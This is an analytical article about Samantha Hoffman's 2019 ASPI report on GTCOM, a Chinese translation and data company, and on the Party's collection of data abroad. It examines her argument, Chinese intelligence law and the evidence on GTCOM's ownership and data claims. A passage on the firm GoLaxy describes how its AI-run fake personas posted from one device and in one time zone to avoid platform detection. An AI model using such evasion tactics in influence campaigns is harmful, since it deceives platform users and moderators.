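# "Engineering Global Consent": the 2019 ASPI report on GTCOM and the Chinese Communist Party's use of data

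## The report, its author and the company it studies

*Engineering Global Consent: The Chinese Communist Party's Data-Driven Power Expansion* is a report by the China analyst Samantha Hoffman, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) on 14 October 2019. Hoffman argues that the Chinese Communist Party gathers data in bulk around the world, often through ordinary technologies that people find useful. She says artificial intelligence can then turn that data into propaganda, intelligence and other tools of Party rule. Her case study is Global Tone Communication Technology (GTCOM), a Beijing company that sells machine translation and data analysis. GTCOM's state-owned parent company answers to the Party's Central Propaganda Department.

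Two newspaper articles indicate that ASPI released the report on Monday 14 October 2019. Zheng gave the day as Monday in the South China Morning Post's *China harvesting data on global scale, Australian report warns*. Li and Wen (2019) did the same in *This App Helps You Learn About China*, a Wall Street Journal article last updated on 14 October. Hoffman summarised her argument in Open Forum's *Engineering consent* and restated it at greater length in *Double-Edged Sword* (2021), which she wrote for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democratic groups abroad.

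### Hoffman and ASPI

Hoffman studied Chinese politics before she wrote about GTCOM. She took a master's degree in modern Chinese studies at Oxford in 2011 and a doctorate in politics and international relations at Nottingham in 2017, according to *Samantha Hoffman, Ph.D*, a biography on file with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. During those years she worked as a consultant for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, and for the information company IHS Markit. In 2018 she was a visiting fellow at MERICS, a research institute in Berlin that specialises in China.

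Her research concerns how the Party understands state security, which in Party usage includes its own hold on power. She interprets Chinese technology in light of that doctrine, asking first what the Party wants and then which products might help it. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* credits her with the phrase "tech-enhanced authoritarianism", which came from this work. She uses it to mean that technology strengthens the Party's long-standing methods of control and seldom creates new ones.

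ASPI is a policy institute in Canberra that the Australian Government established and partly funds. Feakin, Nevill and Hawkins, who worked in its International Cyber Policy Centre, describe the institute as independent and non-partisan. The centre studies cyber security, critical technologies and foreign interference, and it issued Hoffman's report.

### What GTCOM sells

GTCOM was founded in 2013. Its name also appears in English as Global Tone "Communications" Technology, the form Hoffman uses. The company provides services and products ranging from interpreters at international events to software for investors. CIIE's *Exhibition Service* (2018), a listing for visitors to the China International Import Expo in Shanghai, describes GTCOM's customers as governments, enterprises and individual users.

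GTCOM divides its technology into a language family, YeeCloud, and a data family, YeeSight. Its language products include machine translation, speech recognition and, as Hoffman notes in Open Forum, translation devices as well as software. Its data products include tools for particular industries. A company description in IT World Canada lists JoveBird for finance, a general product called Insider and another called Public Safety, with governments, news media and investors among the buyers. Dataversity also lists Spider, which covers news and social networks, and includes government researchers among the likely users of the range.

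The company describes its whole business, which covers both families, as "cross-language big data". Software gathers text in many languages, translates it into one, searches it, picks out people and organisations, and maps the links between them. An investor in Shanghai could follow Portuguese or Arabic coverage of a mining company without reading either language, and a government office could use the same product to follow foreign coverage of a protest. *Eric Yu*, from the industry group TAUS, quotes Yu, the company's chief executive, calling the translation industry "just one part of a much more all-encompassing" business in data.

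Much of this comes from GTCOM's own publicity, which is not fully reliable. A press release in which GTCOM calls itself "the world's leading company in big data and artificial intelligence" is good evidence of what the company offered for sale, but not of its standing. GTCOM does have a real translation business. CIIE's *Global Tone Communication Technology Co., Ltd* (2019), a profile that the Expo has since updated, credits the company with language services for the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing and with two consecutive appearances in a market guide by the research firm Gartner. The profile also lists the 2010 Shanghai Expo, which took place three years before GTCOM existed, so that contract presumably belonged to its parent, China Translation Corporation.

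GTCOM's commercial success is consistent with Hoffman's argument. She thinks such a company can profit from useful services while supporting the aims of the party-state, and she does not treat GTCOM as a front. Useful services also help it collect data, since a translation tool that nobody wanted would bring in very little text.

### How a translation service obtains text

When someone pastes a contract into a translation website or photographs it with an app, the program sends the text over the internet to a server. Encryption may protect the text on the way, but the server has to decrypt it because a translation model works on unencrypted text. The model splits the text into small units, computes a likely translation and returns it, usually within seconds.

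At that moment the operator of the server has the original and the translation. It normally also has the time of the request, a network address and, if the user has signed in, an account name. The operator can delete everything immediately, keep a log for billing or tracing faults, or store the text indefinitely. The user sees the same screen in every case. To keep the contract from the operator, a program must translate it entirely on her own device and upload nothing afterwards.

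Operators have a commercial reason to keep text, whatever their politics. Translation models learn from pairs of matching sentences, and pairs that a human translator has corrected are especially good. GTCOM advertised "the accumulation of massive amounts of linguistic data" as one of the merits of the online platform YeeKit in a release titled *Building A Self-improving Language Ecosystem and Innovative Translation Industry*. YeeKit puts translators, proofreaders, typesetters and project managers into one online workspace, so drafts and corrections pass through GTCOM's system along with the finished document.

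The text people submit for translation can be sensitive because it matters to them and much of it has never been public. Slator, a trade publication for the translation industry, describes YeeCloud as a tool that specialises in documents such as CVs and certificates. A CV contains a person's name, work history, education and usually a telephone number in a single file.

People may also use GTCOM's technology without knowing it. Slator relays Hoffman's finding that Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, has used GTCOM's translation in its own machine-translation service since December 2016, and that the iCIBA translator from the software company Kingsoft uses YeeCloud. Hoffman is concerned about downstream data access, meaning access to data through a product built into another company's service. GTCOM receives the text if Alibaba's service forwards each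 request to a server that GTCOM runs. If Alibaba has instead licensed the model and runs it on its own machines, GTCOM need not receive anything unless their contract provides for it.

Hoffman's statements about GTCOM's data collection differ in strength. In her own summary, she writes without qualification that anything GTCOM's services translate becomes part of the bulk data it collects. GTCOM's terms of use or an inspection of its servers could settle this. In Slator's account of the report, she says more cautiously that, given who supervises GTCOM, it would be no surprise to learn that the company collects data wherever other firms have embedded its translation. This is an inference from ownership. The way online translation works puts GTCOM in a position to keep what its users submit, but that isn't enough to establish either claim.

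GTCOM also collects text that nobody submits to it. Automated programs copy material from news sites and social media, much as a search engine does. JoveEye, a research tool that GTCOM launched in the United States, takes in more than 30 million news articles and 500 million pieces of social data a day, according to Digitalisation World. The people who wrote those posts and articles did not choose GTCOM, and most will never hear of it, but they did publish their words. This public material is easily confused with the text submitted to GTCOM. The very large daily volume that newspapers quoted in 2019 comes from a GTCOM platform for traditional and social media, so it measures public material, not how many private documents the company has kept.

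### The Central Propaganda Department

China's Communist Party has its own hierarchy, which directs the government's ministries. Writers on Chinese politics call the Party and government together the party-state. The Central Propaganda Department, called the Publicity Department in official English texts, belongs to the Party. It dates from 1924 and reports directly to the Central Committee, the body of senior officials below the Party's top leadership.

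The Department guides public opinion and oversees the Party's ideological work, inside China and abroad. It supervises news and publishing, and shares control over appointments at the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Provincial propaganda departments answer to it. A 2018 reorganisation gave it direct charge of the state offices that regulate the press, publishing and film, work that a government agency had done until then.

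GTCOM belongs to a translation corporation, which belongs to a publishing group, and the Propaganda Department oversees publishing. Ordinary publishers come under the same supervision. This chain shows who can give GTCOM instructions, but not what instructions it has received. The Department does have a standing interest in what foreigners think, and it has had at least some direct contact with GTCOM. According to the Expo profile, the Department was one of four official bodies that recognised GTCOM as a national base for exporting language services, along with the commerce and education ministries and the foreign-languages publishing administration.

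### The debate of 2019

When Hoffman's report came out, Western governments were arguing mainly about whether Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, should build their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. They feared espionage first and sabotage second. A supplier of network equipment also writes and updates the software that runs it, so a government able to compel the supplier might intercept traffic or shut a network down. In the same month, ASPI's daily digest carried news that the European Union had identified specific security threats from foreign vendors of such equipment, which put Huawei under closer scrutiny.

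Surveillance was the other main subject. Human Rights Watch's *Data Leviathan* (2019) described a "new totalitarianism" based on the intrusive collection and analysis of data about residents of Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other minorities on a vast scale. Reporters were also investigating the use of Chinese equipment abroad. Hoffman's 2021 paper cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Huawei had helped build eleven monitoring centres in Uganda and that its technicians had assisted intelligence agents who were targeting opposition politicians.

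Hoffman did not dispute any of this, but she told Li and Wen that the focus on 5G, surveillance and espionage, though important, "misses the bigger picture". She complained that people were looking for coercion and theft, while the Party could get much of what it wanted from services that customers were glad to have. ASPI had studied 75 "smart city" projects around the world, most of them involving Huawei, and Hoffman noted in her summary that such projects can include transport systems and parking meters as well as cameras that recognise faces and number plates.

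Hoffman later said that the argument over 5G had "fixated" on companies like Huawei as vehicles for spying and had overlooked the bulk data they gather in the normal course of business. More and better data improves facial and voice recognition, the mapping of relationships between people, and sentiment analysis, in which software judges whether a text is favourable or hostile to its subject. She says other governments want these capabilities too, but she treats the Chinese case separately because a democracy's regulators have little chance of policing what happens to data once a company based in an authoritarian state has it.

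If Hoffman is right, the usual remedies have limited use. An engineer who inspects a Huawei base station is looking for hidden functions that the customer did not buy. GTCOM advertises data collection as its product, so there is no back door to find, and a clean inspection would not resolve her concern.

Two days before Hoffman's report, another study came out on *Xuexi Qiangguo* ("Study the Great Nation"), an app for learning the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, with more than 100 million registered users. The Open Technology Fund, part of the US-financed broadcaster Radio Free Asia, had commissioned the study from the German security company Cure53 and added its own analysis. Li and Wen report that, according to this analysis, code in the Android version could give "superuser" control of a phone, though there was no evidence that anyone had collected data that way. The amount of data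 the app gathered was not unusual for a commercial app, but the app was a concern because the Propaganda Department had developed it. Hoffman's case against GTCOM also relies on ownership. She acknowledged that the techniques were ordinary, citing Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that mined Facebook data around the time of the 2016 US election, as part of a change in how "public sentiment is monitored, analyzed and manipulated".

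Freedom House had also looked beyond Huawei. Seven months earlier, its *China Media Bulletin* (2019) had led with an analysis headed "Worried about Huawei? Take a Closer Look at Tencent", about the Chinese social media company and its services to the Party at home and abroad. But Tencent was already famous, and censorship on its platforms was a familiar complaint. Hoffman chose a company that few people outside the translation industry had heard of, and whose product hardly anyone associated with political control.

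The narrower debate did have a practical advantage, because a government can keep a named supplier out of its 5G network and check afterwards whether it has done so. Writing a rule for every useful service that happens to yield data is much harder. Hoffman acknowledged in her summary that ideal solutions did not yet exist, partly, she said, because research had been neither deep nor forward-looking enough.

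## The argument that data collection serves Party rule

Hoffman does not number the steps of her case. In her summaries of 2019 and 2021 it rests on five premises and a conclusion:

1. The Party understands state security as the security of its own rule, and sees threats to that rule abroad as well as at home.
2. To meet those threats it tries to shape foreign opinion, and to do that it has to know its audiences.
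3. Useful services gather data about those audiences, with the cooperation of the people who use them.
4. Chinese companies that hold such data cannot refuse the party-state.
5. Artificial intelligence can turn the data into influence.

Conclusion: by collecting data through ordinary services, the Party extends its power abroad, even where it coerces nobody and steals nothing.

Party texts give good support for the claims about security and opinion. The claim about artificial intelligence needs technical evidence, which is thinner.

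### Whose security

The Chinese term *guojia anquan* is translated as both "national security" and "state security". Hoffman prefers "state security", which she argues "is about protecting CCP rule above all else". She relies mainly on a 2018 statement in which Xi called the people's security the purpose of state security, political security its "root" and the supremacy of national interests its "criterion". An article in the *People's Liberation Army Daily* defined political security as the protection of sovereignty, political power, the political system, political order and ideology.

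Xi did not quite say that, because he named the people's security as the purpose, and a purpose normally ranks above the means to it. Article 1 of the National Security Law of 2015 also lists the defence of the "people's democratic dictatorship regime" alongside the "fundamental interests of the people", in DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). A defender of the Party could add that every state protects its constitutional order, and that Germany has a domestic intelligence agency named for that task.

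A German government can lose an election without anyone treating the result as a breach of security. In China, though, the Party's rule is part of the order that the security services protect, so a campaign for competitive elections is itself a threat. If political security is the root, the people's security depends on it, and the Party never has to admit a conflict between the two. Hoffman went further in Open Forum, writing that the Party puts its own interests ahead of the Chinese people's. Xi's statement gives no such ranking, but her argument depends only on the Party counting challenges to its rule as security threats.

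Much evidence supports the idea that these threats cross borders. Hoffman cites a 2000 speech in which Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, warned that hostile forces "at home and abroad" were using the internet to compete with the Party for the masses and the young. The Party also fears "colour revolutions", protest movements for democracy that it blames partly on foreigners. The security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 applies to suspects who are abroad. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 similarly describes intelligence work as collecting open or secret information, in China or elsewhere, for purposes that include protecting the governing regime, according to the American analyst Tanner (2017) in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*.

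### Knowing the audience

China blocks many foreign ideas from entering the country, but Hoffman argues that the Party also wants to change what foreigners think and expects to study them first. Her evidence includes remarks made in 2013 by Jiang Jianguo, then Party secretary and a deputy director of the state agency for press, publishing, film and television. Jiang argued that China had to learn how people abroad think and what kinds of message they accept. It could then aim different messages at different audiences and spread its mainstream media around the world.

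Hoffman compares this with advertising. An advertiser finds out who might buy, tries several versions of a message and keeps the ones that work. The Party's methods, she writes, are "not very different", except that it is promoting authoritarian government instead of a product. But an official who wants Brazilians to think better of the Party has no measure as good as an advertiser's sales figures, and may never learn whether the targeting helped.

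Crude propaganda also doesn't require audience research. In June 2020 Twitter removed a network of accounts that it linked to the Chinese state, many of which had spread disinformation about Hong Kong's democracy movement. Hoffman herself says the campaign was not very sophisticated. At most, then, the Party needs to know its audiences to persuade them well.

Chinese officials seem to believe that data collection serves Party rule, and they spend money on it. *1 Key for 1 Lock*, a 2022 study by the American security company Recorded Future, describes a doctrine of "precise communication", or tailoring propaganda to segments of an audience. Recorded Future judges that state media are "almost certainly" among the leading users of the doctrine. This is an analyst's estimate, and the company sells threat intelligence. Stars and Stripes' *China harvests masses of data on Western targets* (2022)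 reported that companies, universities and state media firms had supplied Chinese state bodies with software for collecting data from Western social media.

Much of this collection began with domestic concerns. Mareike Ohlberg of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, traces the industry behind it in *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a study of commercial opinion-monitoring firms. Ohlberg writes that a central directive in 2016 made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents", such as an online scandal about a hospital. Courts, universities and tax bureaus began to buy monitoring services. Even small cities with few foreign connections now want these services to cover Western platforms, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use them.

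Data from abroad can help the Party without changing foreigners' minds. For example, an official who sees an embarrassing story on a foreign platform can censor it before it spreads in China. This supports Hoffman's broad conclusion that foreign data serves Party rule, but gives less support to the narrower idea that the Party uses the data to win foreigners over.

### Useful services and the meaning of "consent"

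Hoffman gives the example of smart electricity meters in Chinese cities. The meters give customers more accurate bills, and their readings may also help police notice "abnormal" use that suggests an illegal gathering. The Party treats both uses as part of "social management", a concept that covers providing services as well as coercion and puts the Party's security ahead of the public's rights.

This is the core of what Hoffman calls tech-enhanced authoritarianism. She traces smart cities back to the "Golden Projects" of the early 1990s, which connected government agencies' information systems, and to later schemes for managing neighbourhoods. Long before it had modern AI, the Party wanted to spot problems early and keep order. New equipment lets officials do this faster and with more data. Residents often welcome the equipment because traffic moves better or an ambulance arrives sooner.

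One difficulty is that almost any digital service fits this description, so fitting it can't be enough for suspicion. A company in California can also reuse data it collected for a harmless purpose. Thorne (2020), in *Evaluating the Utility of Global Data Collection by Chinese Firms*, notes that firms everywhere gather public data in bulk for advertising, and that some of the Chinese companies then in the news had reportedly bought some of their data from North American suppliers. Hoffman answers, as in the 5G debate, that democratic regulators have little power over a company based in China.

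The people whose data is collected may also be different from those who agree to share it. In 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed an agreement with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a national facial-recognition system. As part of the deal, it agreed to send its citizens' biometric data to China, where the data would help the software recognise a wider range of faces. Hoffman says she is unsure whether the agreement ever took effect.

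"Consent" in the title *Engineering Global Consent* could mean agreement to a service, as when a user accepts the terms of a translation app, or public acceptance of a government or policy. The American publicist Edward Bernays used the word in the second sense in his 1947 essay "The Engineering of Consent", about using public relations methods to win public support. Hoffman's summary fits the political meaning better, since she says the Party wants to manage its surroundings "so that public sentiment is favourable to its own interests".

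Agreeing to a service's terms may supply the data for winning political consent, but the two kinds of consent are different and often come from different people. A student in Jakarta who accepts an app's terms has not agreed to think well of the Party. In her 2021 paper, Hoffman also loosened the political meaning, writing that the Party wants sentiment to be favourable or to be "seen to be" favourable. The appearance of support is much easier to achieve, because a few thousand fake accounts can make a policy look popular without changing opinion or requiring detailed knowledge of anyone.

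### Whether a Chinese company can refuse

Hoffman writes that private companies do not have "any genuine power to refuse" when Beijing wants their data. She and many other critics cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. In Tanner's translation, it obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". It also requires them to protect any intelligence secrets they know of.

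Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may ask for this help. Tanner translates the verb as "demand", while the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses "request", which sounds easier to decline. The law also penalizes people who "obstruct" intelligence work. Tanner found no definition of obstruction, no stated right to refuse, and no procedure for suspending an improper demand while someone reviews it.

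Some legal scholars read Article 7 more narrowly. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the Financial Times that it "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu had accepted the obligation to support intelligence work, which may have led readers to conclude the opposite.

Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, a website that publishes Chinese laws in English, made a more detailed case in 2024. He thought it "far from clear" that the drafters meant to require anyone to gather or share information. Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the penalties are for obstruction. The words "according to law" may also bring in limits from other statutes, such as the personal information protection law. Daum also pointed to Article 11, which concerns information about conduct that endangers China's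 security or interests and involves foreign groups. An ordinary sales contract would not normally fall under that article.

The drafting history is inconclusive. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those required to help, but the final version refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner thinks the deletion softened the law but may bring companies little relief in practice. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, reads it as a deliberate choice to cover all kinds of organisations, and adds that a Chinese parent company could instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. Zhong Lun, Huawei's law firm in Beijing, had argued in 2018 that the law did not apply to the company's subsidiaries and employees abroad.

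Practising lawyers disagreed about Huawei too. Zhong Lun told the Financial Times in 2019 that the law did not compel "malicious activities". Lester Ross, a partner at an American firm in Beijing, called it "disingenuous" to argue that no law mentions back doors, since Huawei still had to cooperate with Chinese intelligence. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Chinese firm, said that Huawei could not refuse. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned Zhong Lun's independence because the firm's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei had also cited a review by the firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, but Sinopsis found that the review carried a disclaimer that it was not an opinion on how Chinese law applies.

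Beijing rejects the accusation. In April 2025 South Korea said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had transferred user data abroad without consent. MLex's *China denies data collection, storage requests amid South Korea's DeepSeek allegations* (2025) reports the Foreign Ministry's reply that China has never required, and will never require, companies or individuals to collect or store data unlawfully for the government. This denial covers only unlawful collection and storage, so if requests under Article 7 are lawful in China, it could be true even if officials made such requests every day.

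Companies' actions are better evidence than either the statute or the denial. During the COVID-19 outbreak in early 2020, some private companies refused to give local governments their users' location data, which was more precise than what the state telecommunications firms held. Hoffman reports these refusals herself, but predicts that technology will catch up and that the state will come to enforce such demands automatically. Her prediction does not explain how companies were able to refuse in an emergency, when officials badly wanted the data.

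Hoffman has better evidence from foreign companies. In 2019 Chinese authorities approached the home-rental company Airbnb with an unwritten request for more user data, and an executive resigned over the company's data sharing. In December 2020 American prosecutors accused an employee of the video-call company Zoom of giving user information to Chinese security officials and cutting off calls about the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. If Beijing can put this much pressure on foreign companies, she reasons, a company based in China has no real means of resisting.

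Officials who make an unwritten request are not relying on Article 7, and narrow and broad readers of the law nearly agree on this. Daum accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist. Carlsson writes that the difficulty comes from power relations and custom, and that the law confirmed an existing practice. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form than Hoffman's. A Chinese company can sometimes turn down a local government, but it cannot count on being able to refuse a central security agency that insists. The wording of Article 7 matters even less for GTCOM, because the state owns its parent company and, as owner, can give orders without citing a statute.

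### From data to influence

The claim about AI conflates intention, capability and effect. A company may intend to sway foreign opinion but lack the means, and even if it has software that writes thousands of convincing posts, those posts may not change anyone's mind.

Hoffman's evidence of the Party's intentions is its doctrine and remarks such as Jiang Jianguo's. In 2021 she was more careful about its capability than the title of her report suggests. She wrote that the Party, to a degree, collects data in bulk and decides later how to use it, expecting better tools in future. This is plausible, since storage is cheap and posts can't be collected after they are deleted. It is also hard to refute, because unused data fits the theory as well as a working propaganda system does.

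In 2020 Thorne argued that collecting data is "the easy part" and that the hard part is sorting and interpreting it well enough for someone to act on. To test one company's capability, he examined public reports from TRS Information Technology, a Beijing software company whose listed customers include the Ministry of State Security. One report, on the Black Lives Matter protests in the United States, drew on more than 23.5 million messages and articles. About 62 per cent came from the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, 0.03 per cent (roughly 7,000 items) from Twitter, and 0.02 per cent from Facebook.

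A study of American protests built mainly on Chinese posts is a poor guide to American opinion, because even a large collection of posts can contain very little about the people an analyst wants to understand. Thorne cautions, however, that TRS may have better products than those it shows publicly, and that other Chinese companies appeared stronger in foreign languages.

More direct evidence came from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The New York Times reported on the documents in August 2025, and Vanderbilt University archived them. They leave little doubt about intention. Ohlberg quotes an internal analysis that describes "intelligent propaganda" as a tool of international political struggle and a model for future military operations.

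The documents also show that GoLaxy was experimenting with AI systems that generate and spread comments, reposts and likes with little human help. To avoid detection, each fake persona posts from one device with a stable network address, at hours that fit one time zone. Ohlberg adds that generative AI eases a long-standing shortage of staff who can write well in foreign languages.

GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake people on platforms such as Facebook. Researchers who examined the accounts in its files judged them to be at an early stage and saw no sign of sophisticated campaigns. Most products in the industry still depended on human operators. A company also had to stop platforms from finding and removing its accounts, and by then producing fluent text was no longer the main obstacle.

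Ohlberg reports no measured effect on anyone's opinions. She does describe a cruder harm, in which networks of fake accounts flood a discussion or report a critic's posts in bulk until other people can no longer find the posts. This can silence people without persuading anyone, and it needs almost no data about them.

So GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has tried to do what Hoffman warned about and has built part of it. That makes her 2019 forecast look better than it did then, but it isn't evidence that GTCOM has done the same. Ohlberg does not discuss GTCOM, and GoLaxy grew out of a computing institute, while GTCOM belongs to a translation and publishing group. GoLaxy's work also concerned social media, where people post in public. Ohlberg's account doesn't suggest that it used private documents from a translation service.

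### One contract, step by step

Suppose a Norwegian company wants to sell valves to a Brazilian shipyard, a deal in which China has no part. The shipyard sends a draft contract in Portuguese, and a sales manager at the Norwegian company translates it with a cloud service that has GTCOM's software built into its translation feature. The contract contains prices, delivery dates, and the names and telephone numbers of five people.

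The manager uploaded the contract because the service was useful, but GTCOM collects the text only if the cloud company forwards it and GTCOM keeps it. The manager agreed only to the cloud company's terms, and the shipyard did not agree to any terms.

Then someone in the party-state has to obtain the contract. Article 7 might help an agency that already knew about the contract, but agencies usually would not know it existed. They would get far more from a standing arrangement under which GTCOM searched all incoming text for certain names or passed on whole files. GTCOM's state-owned parent could order this, whether or not it ever has.

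The official who receives the contract also needs a reason to care about it. Valves alone don't provide one, even though the Party defines state security so broadly that almost any document could be relevant. The official might take an interest if one of the five people had campaigned for the Uyghurs, or if the yard also built warships.

The contract would be least useful for shaping opinion. It shows almost nothing about what Norwegians or Brazilians think of China, and a few hundred public posts would show more. Its obvious value is commercial, because a Chinese valve maker would like to know the price. That would be familiar economic espionage, which is not what Hoffman set out to warn about.

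AI offers two less direct routes to influence. Software could extract the five names and match them with other records to map who deals with whom. Someone would then have to use the map, perhaps to send one of the five a tailored message, and the message would have to influence that person. GTCOM could also train its translation models on the contract, which might help propagandists write better Portuguese. But one contract would improve the models very little, and general-purpose language models already write good Portuguese.

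Hoffman is writing about bulk data, so she could fairly object that a single contract is the wrong test. Quantity does help at some of these steps. Among a million contracts, a few will interest an intelligence officer, and a map of business relationships improves with more documents. But whether the cloud company forwards text, and whether GTCOM stores or shares it, depends mostly on system design and company policy, so the answers are likely to be the same for most of the million. If GTCOM deletes everything, for example, having more contracts doesn't help the Party.

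## The evidence on GTCOM and how much it shows

Most of the public evidence about GTCOM comes from the company, its owners or its partners, and such sources rarely show what happens on its servers. There is also less independent confirmation than the number of publications suggests. In 2020, for example, Thorne listed GTCOM among Chinese data companies that others had exposed, but his source for GTCOM appears to be Hoffman's report.

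### Who owns and runs GTCOM

GTCOM's immediate parent, China Translation Corporation, began in 1973 as an office for translating United Nations documents into Chinese. The People's Republic had taken over China's UN seat two years earlier, and the UN wanted it to clear a backlog. China Translation Corporation's *全球契约年度进展报告* (2023), its yearly report to a UN scheme for responsible business, says that Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai endorsed the plan and that the office divided tens of millions of characters of text among 45 universities and colleges.

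The corporation belongs to China Publishing Group, a wholly state-owned company that also has a say in how the corporation is organized. In 2015 the corporation separated its translation business from its publishing business under the group's plan, with the approval of the state press regulator. The Central Propaganda Department now does that regulator's work, so it would presumably have to approve a similar decision today.

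In June 2025 Yu Yang was both chairman of GTCOM and general manager of its parent, China Translation Corporation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *GTCOM Establishes a Strategic Partnership with ITBM* (2025). STM's *Yu Yang*, a biography from an association of academic publishers, also lists Yu as head of both companies. Because one person holds both posts, the parent has little need for a formal channel to instruct GTCOM.

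GTCOM also appears in the accounts of China Publishing & Media Holdings, the group's listed company. Its *2025年半年度报告* (2025) lists GTCOM as a related party to which the company had prepaid about 1.55 million yuan at the end of 2024. China Publishing Group owns 69.79 per cent of the company. GTCOM is not among the twenty subsidiaries that the company holds directly, so it seems to belong to the unlisted part of the group, where it does not have to publish accounts for outside investors.

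Hoffman's description of GTCOM's link to the Department has become stronger over time. In 2019 she wrote in Open Forum that the Department "directly supervises" the state-owned enterprise that owns GTCOM. In a short 2021 case study, she used both "controlled" and "supervised" to describe the Department's relationship with GTCOM itself. Hoffman, Hoja, Lau and colleagues (2023) wrote simply that the Department controls GTCOM, in *About the project*, the introduction to a follow-up ASPI study funded by the US State Department.

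A supervisor can forbid things and punish disobedience, while a controller decides what the company does. The follow-up study's method helps explain the stronger word. Its researchers looked for state-owned companies with direct ties to the propaganda system, and they counted a company as having such a tie if it belonged to China Publishing Group, which they call "Propaganda Department-managed". They worked from company databases, shareholdings, press releases and corporate disclosures, which would rarely contain an order from the Department.

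The same reasoning would imply that the Department controls a chain of coffee shops, because one of the group's publishing houses has started one. But the group is open about its political role. China Publishing & Media Holdings describes its mission as serving the work of the Party and state, and puts publicity for Xi Jinping's ideas first in its publishing plans. It also cites the Department's 2022 guidance on how publishers should adopt new technology. "Supervised" is a safer description than "controlled" of what has been documented. "Controlled" is fair if it means that GTCOM would obey the Department, which few people would doubt, but it shouldn't suggest that the Department runs the company day to day.

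### How much data GTCOM says it collects

According to Hoffman's 2019 summary, GTCOM claimed to collect data in more than 65 languages. One of its platforms, which covers news and social media, was supposed to gather 10 terabytes a day, equivalent to five trillion words of plain text. Hoffman also gives a yearly figure of 2–3 petabytes (2,000–3,000 terabytes), equivalent to 20 billion photos on Facebook. These figures are promotional, and GTCOM had a strong incentive to choose impressive ones.

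The daily and yearly figures do not match. Ten terabytes a day comes to 3.65 petabytes a year, well above the 2–3 petabytes reported. Perhaps ten terabytes was the figure for a busy day, or perhaps GTCOM discarded duplicates before storing the data. In 2021 Hoffman gave the yearly figure as the total for the whole company, which makes the mismatch worse, because one platform would then be collecting more than the company that owns it.

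The word count is also odd, because five trillion words in ten terabytes allows only two bytes per word. An English word takes about six bytes in plain text, including the space after it, so ten terabytes would hold fewer than two trillion English words. But a Chinese character takes two bytes in GBK, an encoding common in China, so someone may have counted characters as words. This inference is most plausible if GTCOM did the conversion, but Slator credits the estimate of five trillion words to Hoffman.

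The length of a typical item is another reason to doubt that anyone counted words. JoveEye, the GTCOM research tool that Digitalisation World described, collects about 530 million items a day, mostly social media posts. If the ten terabytes came from a similar stream, five trillion words would average more than 9,000 words per item, and hardly any social media post is that long. Images, video and web page code probably make up much of the data.

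The claim is still plausible. A single large hard drive could hold ten terabytes in 2019, so a medium-sized technology company could easily have stored that much every day. But the figure measures only the volume of data, not how much the data reveals or how many people it concerns.

### What GTCOM's big-data director said

The most direct evidence about purpose comes from remarks by Liang Haoyu, GTCOM's director of big data. Hoffman traces them to a page that GTCOM published in September 2017 about using "global public big data" to prevent security risks. Liang said that GTCOM was "trying to build up" its ability to recognise objects, settings and human faces. The company would combine this with text and voices to monitor security risks in real time. Liang added that it would in future be able to find a requested face and provide "technical support and assistance for state security".

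In a 2017 presentation, Liang also showed a slide with the claim that open data analysis could supply 90 per cent of "military-grade intelligence data". The figure is less sinister than it sounds, because Western intelligence officers have quoted similar figures for decades to argue for more use of public sources such as newspapers. The slide shows that GTCOM hoped to interest buyers of intelligence, but not that the Chinese military was a customer.

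GTCOM published the remarks itself, so there is little reason to doubt that Liang made them. They show that a senior manager wanted the company to work for state security and was not embarrassed to say so. But people exaggerate in sales pitches to officials, and the part about faces was a plan. Later descriptions omitted that qualification. Zheng reported Hoffman's claim that GTCOM gave Beijing access to tools that included facial and voice recognition. A catalogue entry for the 2019 report at APO, an online library of policy research, describes GTCOM as "responsible for identifying" risks to state security, as if this were an assigned duty.

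GTCOM may well have built the face-recognition system after 2017. Many Chinese companies had such systems by then, and GTCOM could have bought one. Still, Liang's remarks are not evidence of a working product in the way that a contract, a demonstration or a customer would be.

Liang was also talking about open data, meaning news, posts and other material that anyone can read. That explains why GTCOM would collect social media, but it doesn't support the more alarming idea that the company searches the private documents people ask it to translate.

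### Partners and products

Hoffman calls Alibaba Cloud and Huawei GTCOM's "strategic partners". Chinese companies sign strategic cooperation agreements very freely, and some commit the parties to little beyond further talks, so the label alone doesn't show that data moves between GTCOM and either company. A more concrete link is that Alibaba Cloud and Kingsoft's iCIBA use GTCOM's translation.

The most important factual question in the case is whether those services send users' text to GTCOM. In 2019 Hoffman could only infer an answer from ownership. The follow-up study has better evidence. According to *About the project*, GTCOM itself says it has "downstream access" to datasets from the software and internet-connected devices it supplies, mainly to other Chinese technology companies. The study adds that GTCOM uses these datasets to produce insights for state security and propaganda work.

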